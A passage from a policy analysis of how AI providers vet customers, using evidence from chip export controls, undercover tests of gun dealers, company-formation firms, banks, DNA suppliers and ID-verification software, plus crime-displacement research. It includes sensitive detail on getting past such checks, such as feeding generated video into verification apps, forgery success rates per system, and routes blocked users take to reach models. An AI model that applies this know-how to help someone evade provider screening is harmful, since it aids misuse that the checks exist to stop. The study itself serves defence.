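Megaspeed denies breaking any rule. It said in December 2025 that inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also says the claims were investigated and debunked. But in December 2026 prosecutors charged Shuwei Shao with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). Shao heads a Chinese electronics company that works with Megaspeed. The indictment is an accusation against Shao, not Megaspeed.

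Reports differ on how many of Megaspeed's chips went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* repeats a claim that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, helped bring in more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and move 240,000 of them to China. At about $31,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, $7.5 billion would buy about 240,000 chips, so the claim implies that nearly everything Megaspeed bought went to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals and writes only that some of the chips may have gone there. Johnson's account is easier to reconcile with the inspections.

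The inspections may have been accurate but missed remote use of the chips. An inspector who counts chips in a Malaysian data centre can confirm that nobody has removed them, but can't see who is using them over the internet. Until November 2026, renting such chips to a Chinese company was generally legal anyway.

Nvidia's part in the inspections is also a concern. A manufacturer knows its products best and can trace serial numbers, but it also earns billions from the customer it is checking. A regulator would be unwise to rely on a seller's word about such a large customer. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records and many months after they became suspicious.

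### Have penalties changed how exporters behave?

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it restored deterrence in 2025. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, one case, against the chip-design software company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. One large settlement is little evidence of whether the average exporter has become more careful. The list of criminal convictions is no better a measure, because it includes people who trafficked heroin or shipped stolen cars.

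How well a fine deters depends on its size relative to the profit and on the chance of getting caught. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling drives to the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei. BIS said the fine was more than twice the profit on the sales. If a fine were exactly twice the profit, a company that cared only about money would still expect to gain from the sales if it thought its chance of getting caught was below 50%.

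In February 2026, BIS imposed a stiffer fine on Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The company paid $252 million, the legal maximum, for exports to a firm on the Entity List. The maximum is normally twice the value of the goods, so these were worth about $126 million. If the profit margin was 30 percent, Applied Materials would have earned $38 million, and a 15 percent chance of getting caught would have been enough to wipe out the expected profit.

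The best evidence of a change in conduct comes from cutting off a company's supplies. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE settled for $1.19 billion in 2017 after shipping American equipment to Iran and North Korea. A year later BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and cut it off from American suppliers. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To regain access, it paid another $1 billion, replaced its leadership and accepted outside monitors. This is only one company, but ZTE clearly responded to the loss of supplies in a way it had not responded to a very large fine.

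### A model stays with its provider

A chip exporter normally has to send someone to a building to learn whether the chips are still there. An AI provider handles every request its customers make, so it can check all its accounts continuously, whereas BIS made 1,840 visits in a year. The provider can also cut off any customer, as BIS did with ZTE, and can do it within minutes. Neither BIS nor a gun dealer can take back goods that have already been delivered.

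After a provider withdraws access, a company that has distilled the model keeps the answers it collected, and a hacker keeps the malware. When the customer is a reseller, the provider also has the Malaysian inspector's problem, because it can watch the traffic without knowing who is behind it. Constant monitoring helps only if someone acts on the results. A provider that closes a suspicious account but takes months to block the payment card behind it repeats the mistake BIS made with its watch list.

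Export controls have raised the price of servers in China by about 50 percent and nearly doubled the price of controlled Chinese goods in Russia, while transfer stations sell access to Claude for 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. A smuggler has to get each chip from someone who paid for it, whereas transfer stations can keep prices low by using shared subscriptions, free credits and stolen accounts. Until providers close off those sources, a ban on customers in China will add less to the price of a model than export controls add to the price of a chip.

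## How well do sellers spot false identities and go-betweens when tested?

Most sellers did badly when researchers or government agents tested them undercover. In one test, half the gun dealers were willing to sell to a caller who said the gun was for someone else. In another, nearly every DNA supplier shipped pieces of a deadly virus to a customer with no laboratory. Many of these sellers failed because they didn't ask or had no legal duty to refuse, not because they were fooled, so better forgery detection would not have helped.

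An undercover test can measure the miss rate, the share of false buyers that sellers fail to catch, which case files can't. When an export inspector finds nothing wrong at a warehouse in Malaysia, nobody knows whether the customer was honest or the inspector overlooked something. When a test buyer brings a forged licence, the testers know the seller should refuse. If sellers serve 30 of 100 such buyers, the miss rate is 30 percent. A good test also includes ordinary customers, because a seller who turned everyone away would have a miss rate of zero.

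### Gun dealers on the phone

For *Buying a handgun for someone else*, published in 2003, Sorenson and Vittes had callers phone 120 handgun dealers in 20 large American cities and tell each one of three stories, chosen at random. When callers said they wanted the gun for themselves, 87.5 percent of dealers were willing to sell. About 70 percent were willing when the gun was a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, which is legal. When the caller said only that the partner "needs it", which would make the sale illegal, 52.5 percent were still willing. The illegal request therefore deterred about 40 percent of the dealers who would otherwise have sold. Another 20 dealers were told that the partner wasn't allowed to buy a gun, and four of them agreed to sell anyway.

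In 2005, two women phoned California gun retailers with a similar story. Of the 149 who answered, 30 (20 percent) agreed to the sale and 104 refused. Nearly half of those who agreed also warned the caller that she would be responsible for what her boyfriend did with the gun. California polices gun shops more closely than most states, which may partly explain the lower figure. Retailers said yes much less often to the woman who sounded younger, although both women used the same script.

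The California retailers who agreed on the phone had sold no more guns that police later traced than the retailers who refused. One reason may be that the question was too vague, since many retailers assumed the gun was a gift. Agreeing on the phone is therefore weak evidence that a retailer supplies criminals.

These calls tested whether dealers would refuse a go-between, not whether they could spot one. A real straw buyer says the gun is for themselves, which is much harder to catch. The best figure for hidden go-betweens is still from Philadelphia, where a former federal agent found obvious warning signs for 11 of 27 straw buyers. That figure came from court papers rather than a test.

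### Forged licences

For GAO's *Firearms Purchased From Federal Firearm Licensees Using Bogus Identification* (2001), federal agents tested the document check in person. They used ordinary office equipment to make driving licences in invented names, then visited gun shops in five states. They bought seven guns from five shops, and the shops followed the law, with one possible exception.

The procedure was at fault, because the FBI's system searches for a criminal record under the name on the licence, and an invented person has no record. GAO calls this a "negative check", because it can show that a known felon is trying to buy a gun but can't show who the buyer is. An AI provider's check against sanctions lists has the same weakness.

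The exception was a pawnshop in Santa Fe, New Mexico. When the background check on the first agent was delayed, the salesperson suggested a straw purchase, in which the agent's companion would buy the pistol and give it to him. The companion, also an agent with a forged licence, cleared the check at once, and the first agent paid with his own credit card.

Five shops are too few to give a reliable miss rate. Even if shops generally missed only 55 percent of such forgeries, the chance of all five failing would be about 1 in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

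### Shell companies without an owner's name

A much larger test covered firms that set up companies for other people. Someone who controls a shell company, which has no real business of its own, can use it to hold money or open accounts without appearing by name. International rules therefore require that investigators be able to find that person, the beneficial owner. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of emails, one around 2011 and one in 2020 and 2021, from fictitious consultants who asked for a company and asked which identity documents they would need.

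In the first round the consultants sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 firms.

| Answer | Emails | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 4,365 | |
| Refused | 747 | 27% |
| Asked for ID | 1,418 | 51% |
| Needed no ID | 616 | 22% |

American firms rarely answered, but of the 336 answers that offered a company, 274 (82 percent) came with no ID requirement. Some of these firms might have asked for a passport before completing the sale, since the consultants did not go on to buy the companies they were offered.

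A determined customer doesn't care about the average firm, because one careless firm is enough. Findley and colleagues calculate that a customer needed about 11 approaches, on average, to get an offer with no ID. If each approach has an independent 8.7 percent chance, as in the first round, then 25 emails would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.087)²⁵ ≈ 90 percent.

In the second round, the share of approaches that led to an offer without ID rose slightly, to 10 percent. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so this is not good evidence that firms' checks got worse. But the checks showed no sign of improvement either, though many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership over the preceding decade.

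### Banks that asked everyone the same questions

The follow-up with banks set a harder test by checking whether they look more closely at suspicious customers. For *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real companies in places with very different reputations and emailed about 5,000 banks to ask for an account. A company from New Zealand should have worried a bank much less than one from Papua New Guinea, which has a reputation for corruption, or one linked to Pakistan, which the researchers used to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Some emails also demanded secrecy. The researchers varied the stated turnover from $500,000 to $30 million to see whether banks would take more risks for a richer customer.

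Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that the banks' answers barely changed with the risk or the money involved, though banks did refuse more often when the company was Pakistani or the customer demanded secrecy. International rules call for banks to respond to risk by asking for more documents, but the banks that reacted tended to turn the customer away instead. The 116 scholars whom the researchers asked to predict the results expected far larger differences.

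Findley and colleagues favour the explanation that banks follow scripts. Staff ask every company for the same documents because the manual lists them, and the manual leaves them little room to judge one customer against another. This matters for AI providers that ask what a customer will use a model for, because the question is only a formality if the answer never changes what happens next.

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports a more basic mistake in about a third of the replies that asked for identification, which didn't specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's. The emails came from research assistants who represented the companies but didn't own them, so an assistant's passport might have been enough. A criminal could use an employee or a paid stranger in the same way.

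Only 22.7 percent of the emails to banks got an answer, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some banks may have read the email, disliked it and not replied. But about 75 percent of the banks also ignored a harmless question that the researchers sent before the experiment, so screening probably doesn't explain most of the missing replies.

### Pieces of a pandemic virus

For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and of the gene for ricin, a poison, from 38 companies that make DNA to order for laboratories. UNMC, an American university medical centre, dates the test to October 2023. The customer used a pseudonym, had published nothing in molecular biology and gave the office address of a non-profit without a laboratory. The researchers disguised the fragments only lightly, so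 a supplier following US government guidance should have recognised them.

Thirty-six of the 38 suppliers shipped. Only one asked for proof that a responsible third party had authorised the work. That supplier had noticed the ricin but sent the influenza fragments without comment. Law enforcement officials then told the researchers that they would speak to the suppliers. Some weeks later the researchers ordered undisguised influenza fragments from eight American firms outside the industry's screening consortium, and all eight shipped them.

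Several members of the consortium told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them anyway, because each fragment was legal and harmless by itself. The 95 percent miss rate therefore can't show that the screening software doesn't work. The suppliers said that anyone who held up such orders would lose customers to a less careful competitor. They also had no way of knowing that the same customer was ordering the other pieces elsewhere. AI providers have the same problem when a distiller spreads its requests over several platforms.

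The test also used only one kind of customer, so it doesn't show whether suppliers would have treated a known laboratory differently. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan for 2024 and 2025 that would vary both the customer and the sequence, which could separate the effects of the two.

### Checking a passport through a phone

An AI provider normally sees a customer's identity document through a phone camera. Software then checks whether the document is genuine, whether its photo matches a selfie, and whether the selfie shows a live person rather than a picture or a mask. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for each of these checks in 2025.

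The document check was the weakest. Investigators supplied forged documents, and five of the seven systems accepted too many of them to meet the department's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. The department identified the systems only by number, but the figures Microblink published for its own product fit system 6.

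| System | Forged documents accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (apparently Microblink) | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| 3 | Just under 5.7% | Not given |
| 5 | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | Over 10% | Over 97% |

System 4 accepted forgeries more often than genuine documents, so it would have done better with its answers reversed.

Comparing faces went better, with ten of 16 systems meeting the minimum standards and five meeting the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. The best of 18 systems for detecting a live person let no attacks through, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. But the choice of product matters a great deal. In an earlier round, the median system missed 2 percent of attacks with screens and printouts, while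 another missed 88 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

Good face matching doesn't make up for a weak document check. Someone who puts their own photo on a forged passport will pass the face comparison and the liveness check, so only the document check can catch them. A thief with someone else's genuine passport will pass the document check but must still get past the face comparison. A recruited straw buyer passes all three checks because they use their own face and a genuine document.

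If someone holds an AI-generated face up to the camera on a screen, the system can look for traces of the screen, but there are none to find when generated video is fed into the app in place of the camera's picture. A system that stops every printout and mask may therefore still fail against video fed in this way, so buyers should ask for a separate test of it.

The difference between a good and a bad document check is large for anyone who needs many accounts. Take the roughly 25,000 accounts in the Alibaba campaign, and suppose that every account had required a document and that each forgery had an independent chance of getting through. With system 5, the operators would have needed about

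25,000 ÷ 0.138 ≈ 181,000 forgeries,

and with system 6 about 2.8 million. The second number is hardly practical, so a good check would have pushed the operators towards real recruits with real passports. A hacker who needs a single account would need about seven forgeries against system 5 and 114 against system 6, and a provider that blocked the applicant after two or three failures would stop most such attempts.

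### Nobody seems to have tested the AI providers

No one appears to have published an undercover test of an AI provider's own vetting. Researchers have bought access from unofficial resellers, but they were testing whether the model was the one advertised, not whether the seller checked its customers. The government's results on document checks don't show how well Persona, which checks documents for Anthropic, would perform, because the department didn't name the systems tested.

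A test of a trusted access programme would be fairly easy to design. Some applicants would use forged passports, some would use real passports but invent a career in security research, and some would be genuine researchers secretly applying for somebody else. Honest researchers would also apply, for comparison. The go-betweens would be the most valuable group to include, because none of the tests described here measures how often a seller spots a go-between who hides the arrangement.

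### Did the threat of a penalty help?

| Seller tested | What the seller had to check | Result | Penalty for a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun dealers, by phone | Who the gun was for | 52.5% willing nationally, 20% in California | Criminal charges or loss of licence, though both are rare |
| Gun shops, in person | The document | Five of five sold | None, if the shop followed the procedure |
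| Company-formation firms | The customer's identity | 22% of replies required no ID | Varies by country; many firms are unregulated |
| Banks | Ownership and risk | Hardly any difference between risky and safe customers | Fines, sometimes in the billions of dollars |
| DNA suppliers | The purpose | 36 of 38 shipped, one asked for proof | None, since the fragments were legal |

The DNA suppliers and the gun shops that were shown forged licences generally faced no penalty, and nearly all of them sold to the test buyers. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a policy group's report, notes that the United States still has no universal screening requirement for DNA suppliers. But banks face the largest fines in the table and still didn't tell risky customers from safe ones. Adding a sentence about penalties to the email made no significant difference to the banks' responses, though a customer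 who mentions the rules is a much weaker threat than a regulator.

Comparisons within one industry are more useful, because gun shops and banks differ in many ways besides the penalties they face. Offshore centres such as the Cayman Islands came under heavy international pressure to reform. A customer there had to approach more than 25 firms, on average, before one offered to set up a company without ID, compared with about 10 in the rich OECD countries that had pressed for the rules. Across jurisdictions, though, formal rules accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in firms' behaviour.

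DNA suppliers also responded to a law. In 2024 they learned that French rules covered some fragments, and Edison and colleagues report that screening then spread among suppliers to French researchers, including some that had earlier turned down free screening tools. Tests may also improve conduct. *Compliance Checks Decrease Cigarette Sales Rates to Pseudo-Underaged Mystery Shoppers*, a controlled study in Sweden, found that shops sold cigarettes to young-looking buyers less often after inspectors began checking the shops. A bank may pay a billion-dollar fine years after a scandal, but no regulator penalises it for treating one risky enquiry like any other. Sellers probably respond more to a rule that covers the exact check they skip, especially if the next customer might be an inspector.

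### How many real offenders try?

A miss rate alone doesn't show how much harm gets through, because that also depends on how many bad buyers try. If sellers miss 20 percent of them, ten succeed when 50 try in a year, and 1,000 succeed when 5,000 try.

Sellers' own records can help a little. In HealthDay's *Survey Finds Illegal Firearm Purchases, Thefts Are Common*, American gun dealers and pawnbrokers reported that illegal attempts to buy guns were common, though only 37 percent of those surveyed replied. Dealers can count only the attempts they notice. A test can correct for the rest. If dealers notice 80 attempts in a year and tests put their miss rate at 20 percent, the total would be

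80 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 100 attempts, of which 20 succeeded.

An AI provider could make the same estimate from the applications it refuses as fraudulent.

The estimate depends on how realistically the test buyers behave. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?*, a review of test purchases of tobacco, found that young testers who behaved as real teenagers do were much more likely to get cigarettes than those who followed the usual strict rules. Criminals have practised and can choose the most careless seller, so the real miss rate is probably higher than the tested one. If so, the numbers of attempts and successes would also be higher.

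## How much of the blocked demand moves elsewhere?

If other kinds of crime prevention are a guide, usually only part of the blocked demand moves elsewhere. Evaluations of locks, cameras, police patrols and ID checks mostly find that crime doesn't move, or that less crime moves than is prevented. Blocked AI customers probably move more often, because switching to another model is easy. How much harm they can still do depends on how capable that model is and whether anyone monitors their use of it.

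### Displacement and its opposite

Displacement happens when blocked buyers move to another seller, product, place or method. Someone Anthropic turns away might go to a competitor, download an open-weight model, connect through another country, or pay a straw buyer to open the account.

Criminologists divide displacement slightly differently, by place, time, target, tactics and type of offence. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, adds a sixth kind, in which a new sort of offender takes up the opportunity. In its example, after the port of Rotterdam tightened security, employees of port companies and government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing security checks or handing over information and access cards. An AI provider that verifies companies strictly should expect criminals to seek similar help from some of those companies' employees.

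Displacement can still leave the public better off. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, an American centre that advises police, calls displacement "benign" when the displaced crime does less harm than the original. For example, it would be benign if a hacker had to use a weaker model and broke into fewer systems as a result.

A control sometimes also reduces offences it did not target, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may overestimate how far the control reaches, or decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort. For example, a fraudster who fails one AI provider's identity check might wrongly assume that every provider runs the same check.

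### How often evaluations find each

The standard review, Guerette and Bowers's *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (2009), covers 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder or riskier to commit. It found signs of displacement in 26 percent of the instances where an evaluation looked for displacement or diffusion, and signs of diffusion in 27 percent. This breakdown comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

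| What might change | Times examined | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactics | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Diffusion is more common than displacement only for place. Of the 300 examinations of other kinds of movement, 28 percent found displacement and 17 percent found diffusion. People often cite the bottom row as proof that the two are equally likely, but that row includes the examinations of place. A police patrol can make the next street safer too, but a blocked AI customer changes seller, product or tactics, and the evidence on those kinds of movement is thinner and less encouraging.

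The size of the displacement matters more than how often it occurs. In the thirteen evaluations with enough data to compare the two, the measures on average prevented more crime than they moved to nearby places. An earlier review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three.

CREST's review, which covers studies published up to March 2021, looks worse at first. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 percent) found some. But this counts whole studies, and a study that looks for displacement in several ways has several chances to find it. The evaluations in the older review made 5.6 examinations each on average. If each examination had an independent 26 percent chance of finding displacement, the share of studies finding it at least once would be

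1 − 0.74^5.6 ≈ 81 percent.

Examinations within one study aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but 55 percent doesn't suggest that displacement has become more common. CREST also reports diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that tried to measure it, and concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement. We doubt that the two percentages are comparable, because researchers may choose to measure diffusion where they already expect it.

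Both reviews rest on many weak studies. Guerette and Bowers counted any evidence "consistent with" displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that their numbers are only a general guide. Studies can also miss offenders who move to a distant city or to a crime that few victims report, such as online fraud.

### Who moves and who gives up

The most relevant success in this literature comes from Sweden, where new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud. Researchers looked for a rise in a range of other crimes and found none. Presumably, cheque fraud had been an easy way to make money for many of the people doing it, and they had no equally easy crime to turn to.

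According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and how close those alternatives are. A casual shoplifter won't travel across town just because the local supermarket has installed better security. A career criminal is more likely to keep going, but still needs time to find new places and learn new methods, so crime falls at least for a while.

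On all three counts, the AI customers who worry governments most are likely to move. Companies that distil a rival's model have a lot of money at stake. Anyone who can write a prompt for one model can write it for another, and the alternatives are all online. ARTEX, the hacking agent used against South Korean financial firms, connects to whatever outside model its user chooses, so switching means changing a setting. A bored teenager who wants to try writing malware is more like the shoplifter, and an identity check might well put them off.

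### Where criminals get their guns

Licensed gun dealers are the closest large example of sellers who screen buyers while competing with sellers who don't. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports on interviews with 24,848 American prisoners in 2016. About one in five had a gun during the offence. Of those who said where they got it, 43 percent named the street or the underground market, 25 percent an individual such as a friend or relative, and 6 percent theft. Only 8 percent had bought or traded for it with a licensed dealer at a shop, market or gun show, and most of those said the dealer ran a background check. Another 11 percent got the gun as a gift or had someone buy it for them, which would include straw purchases.

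Surveys in Chicago found that even fewer respondents had bought their guns at a gun store. In one at the Cook County Jail, two of 99 had, according to the Chicago Maroon. In a later survey by Pollack, Cook and White, the share was 1.7 percent, while 57 percent had got their main gun from a friend or acquaintance, UChicago News reports.

These surveys show that armed offenders rarely need a shop, but not how many people the shops' checks stopped, because someone who was refused a gun and gave up would not appear among prisoners who had one. The trend is a little more informative. *The Limited Impact of the Brady Act* (Cook and Ludwig, 2013) reports that in the 1980s, when most states did not require background checks, about a fifth of prisoners had got their guns directly from a licensed dealer. The drop to 8 percent is what we would expect if checks pushed some buyers out of the shops, though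 the two surveys covered different prisoners and their questions were not identical.

Gun buyers who turn from shops to the illegal market spend more money or go to more trouble. Cook, Ludwig and colleagues (2007), in *Underground Gun Markets*, interviewed gang members, gun dealers, thieves and others in Chicago and found considerable transaction costs. Because the market is illegal and has few traders, sellers are hard to find. Transfer stations, by contrast, advertise openly.

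### What happened after the Brady Act

From February 1994, the Brady Act required licensed dealers across the United States to run background checks on handgun buyers, with a five-day waiting period. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia already had equivalent rules. *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act* (Ludwig and Cook, 2000) compared them with the 32 states where the rules were new, over the four years before and the four years after the Act took effect.

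Ludwig and Cook found no detectable effect on homicide. The rate of gun homicides with adult victims fell by 0.12 per 100,000 more in the states with new rules than in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval running from a fall of 1.12 to a rise of 0.88. That interval is so wide that the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Dealers in the newly covered states turned away about 44,000 applicants in 1996, and Ludwig and Cook projected from a Californian study that this would prevent about eight homicides, far too few to detect in state statistics.

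Suicide is where the study comes closest to measuring displacement directly. Among people aged 55 and over, gun suicides fell by 0.92 per 100,000, about 6 percent, while suicides by other means rose by 0.38. If both estimates are right, a change of method offset

0.38 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 41 percent

of the reduction. The rise in other methods may be chance, however, and so may the fall in the total. The drop in gun suicides also appeared only in states that gained a waiting period as well as a check, which suggests that the delay did more than the screening.

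In later work, Cook and Ludwig attribute the weak result on homicide mainly to private sales, which the Act did not cover and which gave blocked buyers the easiest way to get a gun. Their other explanation does not involve displacement. Nearly three in five people who committed homicide in Illinois in 2001 had no felony conviction in the previous ten years, so many of them could have passed the check. An AI provider that refuses only people on official lists would likewise accept most first-time hackers.

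### Guns that cross state lines

When one state tightens its gun laws, traffickers can buy in another. Knight (2013), in *State Gun Policy and Cross-State Externalities*, used police traces to map where crime guns were first sold and where they turned up. Guns tended to flow from states with weak laws to states with strict ones, and mostly between nearby states.

The 2011 working-paper version of Knight's study found that about a third of the guns traced in 2009 came from another state. Knight scored each state's gun laws from 0 to 10. One extra law in the destination state was associated with as much additional inflow as moving the source state about 230 kilometres closer. The pattern held after Knight accounted for gun owners who had moved house. One trafficker reported buying guns in Virginia for $150 to $200 and selling them in New York for $500 to $600.

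Knight also estimated how far weak gun laws in other states undermine strict ones. New Jersey scored 10, one point for each law. Criminals there had as much access to guns as they would have had if every state had scored 8.2, so weaker laws elsewhere cancelled out the equivalent of about two of New Jersey's ten laws. The estimate depends on a simple model in which every law counts equally, but it suggests that strict laws can keep most of their effect even when a neighbour's laws are weak.

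Much of the blocked demand can still move elsewhere when a place with weaker laws is nearby. Illinois had eight of the ten laws but bordered three states with much weaker ones, and The Trace reports that 60 percent of the guns recovered in Chicago between 2013 and 2016 were first sold in another state. AI users can send a request to a server in another country as easily as to one across the street, so an AI provider gets almost none of the protection that distance gives New Jersey.

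Some buyers no longer need a seller of finished guns. *Ghost guns and crime* (De Biasi, Braga and colleagues, 2024) describes the growing use of homemade guns without serial numbers in violent crime. Someone who makes a gun at home can avoid a dealer's background check, and police can't trace the gun to a first sale.

### Where a blocked AI customer can go

The first substitute for a blocked customer is another company with laxer checks. Its model may be just as good, and it can still monitor what the customer does. For example, OpenAI and Google served Chinese-owned companies in Singapore that Anthropic would have refused, and both could see the accounts.

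A transfer station offers the same model, if it delivers what it advertises. The established resale trade in China makes this a realistic option for people with little technical skill. The original provider still receives the requests but can't tell who sent them.

People blocked by a provider's customer checks can turn to open-weight models, which don't require an account. Anyone with the right skills can also train away these models' safeguards. The largest ones need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which could in principle check its customers. Someone who owns or rents suitable machines can avoid those checks by running the model themselves.

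A buyer will normally take the best substitute within reach. If transfer stations are easy to use, it hardly matters how good open-weight models are, because the buyer can get the original model through them. If only one company screens its customers, they can move to an equally good model from a laxer competitor, which is an argument for a legal duty over voluntary checks. If all the leading companies have to screen, and can keep transfer stations from getting accounts, buyers are left with open-weight models, and the value of screening depends on how far those models lag behind the leading companies' models.

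### How far behind are open-weight models?

The general ability of the best open-weight models is some months behind that of the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. This gap is an average over many kinds of task, so the gap in hacking or biology may be larger or smaller.

The number of months by which open-weight models trail the stronger, screened models is also a poor measure of the difference in harm they could do. If a task is easy enough for both, the weaker model does it about as well, and screening access to the stronger one achieves little. If only the stronger model can do the task, screening keeps that capability from blocked buyers until open-weight models catch up. The two may be equally dangerous to a small firm with a badly protected website, while the stronger one may be far more dangerous to software that experts have been hardening for years.

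In the South Korean break-ins, an unskilled attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model. This is the best evidence that cheap substitutes are already good enough for some attacks, but it doesn't show that the same attacker could have broken into a well-protected bank.

Biology has no comparable case. A model that only summarises textbooks adds little for someone who can already get the books, while one that can diagnose why an experiment failed might add a great deal. To measure the gap between closed and open-weight models, testers would have to give both the same laboratory problems, with the open-weight models' safeguards removed, since a malicious user would remove them.

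When open-weight models lag behind closed ones, screening customers mostly delays misuse. If open-weight models take six months to match a new hacking ability, screening delays the ability's spread by about six months. Unless defenders use that time to repair their software, the same attacks will just happen later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first so that they could make such repairs.

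Customer checks can also affect how long the gap between closed and open models lasts. American agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling closed models, and some of these companies publish their models' parameters. Stopping a distiller may therefore slow the improvement of the models that other blocked customers would turn to. For this reason, blocking a distiller matters far more than blocking one hacker, even though the distiller attacks nobody.

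### A formula for the harm avoided

A simple formula combines the share of buyers who move with what they can still do:

harm avoided = B × (1 − m × r)

B is the number of bad buyers the check blocks, and m is the share of them who move to a substitute. The last term, r, is the harm a buyer who moves can still do, as a fraction of the harm they would have done with the original model. The check prevents all of that harm if nobody moves (m = 0) and none of it if everyone moves to an equally good model (m = 1 and r = 1).

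In an invented example, 100 buyers are blocked, each of whom would have done one unit of harm, and 70 of them move elsewhere.

| | Small gap (r = 0.9) | Large gap (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the check | 100 | 100 |
| Harm by the 70 who move | 63 | 21 |
| Harm avoided | 37 | 79 |

The same check prevents about twice as much harm when the substitute is poor as when it is good. Making it harder for buyers to move helps most when the substitute is good. If only 50 buyers moved, the harm avoided would rise from 37 to 55 units with the good substitute, but only from 79 to 85 with the poor one.

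The 26 percent from the crime reviews is the share of examinations that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it would be a mistake to use it as m in this formula. Nobody has a good estimate of m for AI customers, and it surely differs between a student and a state hacking group. Even with an accurate average for m, the formula would overstate the harm avoided if the 30 who give up are mostly amateurs and the 70 who move include every professional.

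### Losing sight of the user

So far the example leaves out the monitoring these people would have faced as customers. A provider that monitors its accounts will catch some of them before they do harm, but nobody monitors those who are turned away and run a model on their own machines instead.

Suppose monitoring would have stopped 40 of the 100 buyers in time, and that those who move run an open-weight model that nobody monitors. Without the check, the 60 buyers whom monitoring misses do 60 units of harm. With the check, the 70 who move do 21 units if the capability gap is large, so blocking them is still right. If the gap is small, they do 63 units, and the check makes things slightly worse. In that case r in the formula is above 1, because the weaker model's lower ability no longer makes up for the missing supervision.

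The provider also loses evidence when someone runs a model on their own hardware. It receives no requests, and so none of the details that let Anthropic trace distillers to particular companies.

This is a reason not to close every doubtful account. A provider could keep a customer it suspects on a limited service, without the riskiest capabilities, and watch what they do. This works only if the provider spots the warning signs and acts before the damage is done, and if the customer doesn't notice and leave. It also works better for hacking than for biology, because a hacking attack usually takes many requests, while in biology a few conversations may be enough. Monitoring would therefore catch fewer people in biology, so a provider gives up less chance of catching them if it turns suspected customers away.

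## Who should check when access passes through a reseller or an agent?

The business that deals directly with a user should check who the user is, and the provider should check that business and watch its traffic. A provider that sells through a reseller sees only the reseller's account, and only the reseller may be able to see the user. AI agents cause a similar problem, because an agent may use a verified person's account while taking instructions from someone else or from another agent.

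### How platforms and aggregators handle users now

A company that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock has its account with AWS but also agrees to Anthropic's terms, which appear in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. The customer must cooperate with reasonable requests from Anthropic to verify its identity or its use of the model. It may not resell Claude without Anthropic's approval, and it is responsible for all activity under its account. Anthropic can therefore ask any of these customers for proof of identity, but it needs a reason to ask, and AWS holds the account details.

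On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, while customers sign in and manage access through Microsoft. Automatic safeguards can send suspicious content to Anthropic's safety staff, according to InfoQ (2026), so Anthropic may learn of misuse without a report from Microsoft. For models that Microsoft sells directly, its own staff review prompts for abuse, and some large customers may apply to have this monitoring changed.

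Customers often object when a developer wants to see more of their data. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, the launch terms required customers to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic for 30 days of storage and possible human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes a user with health data who had the legally required privacy contract with AWS but not with Anthropic.

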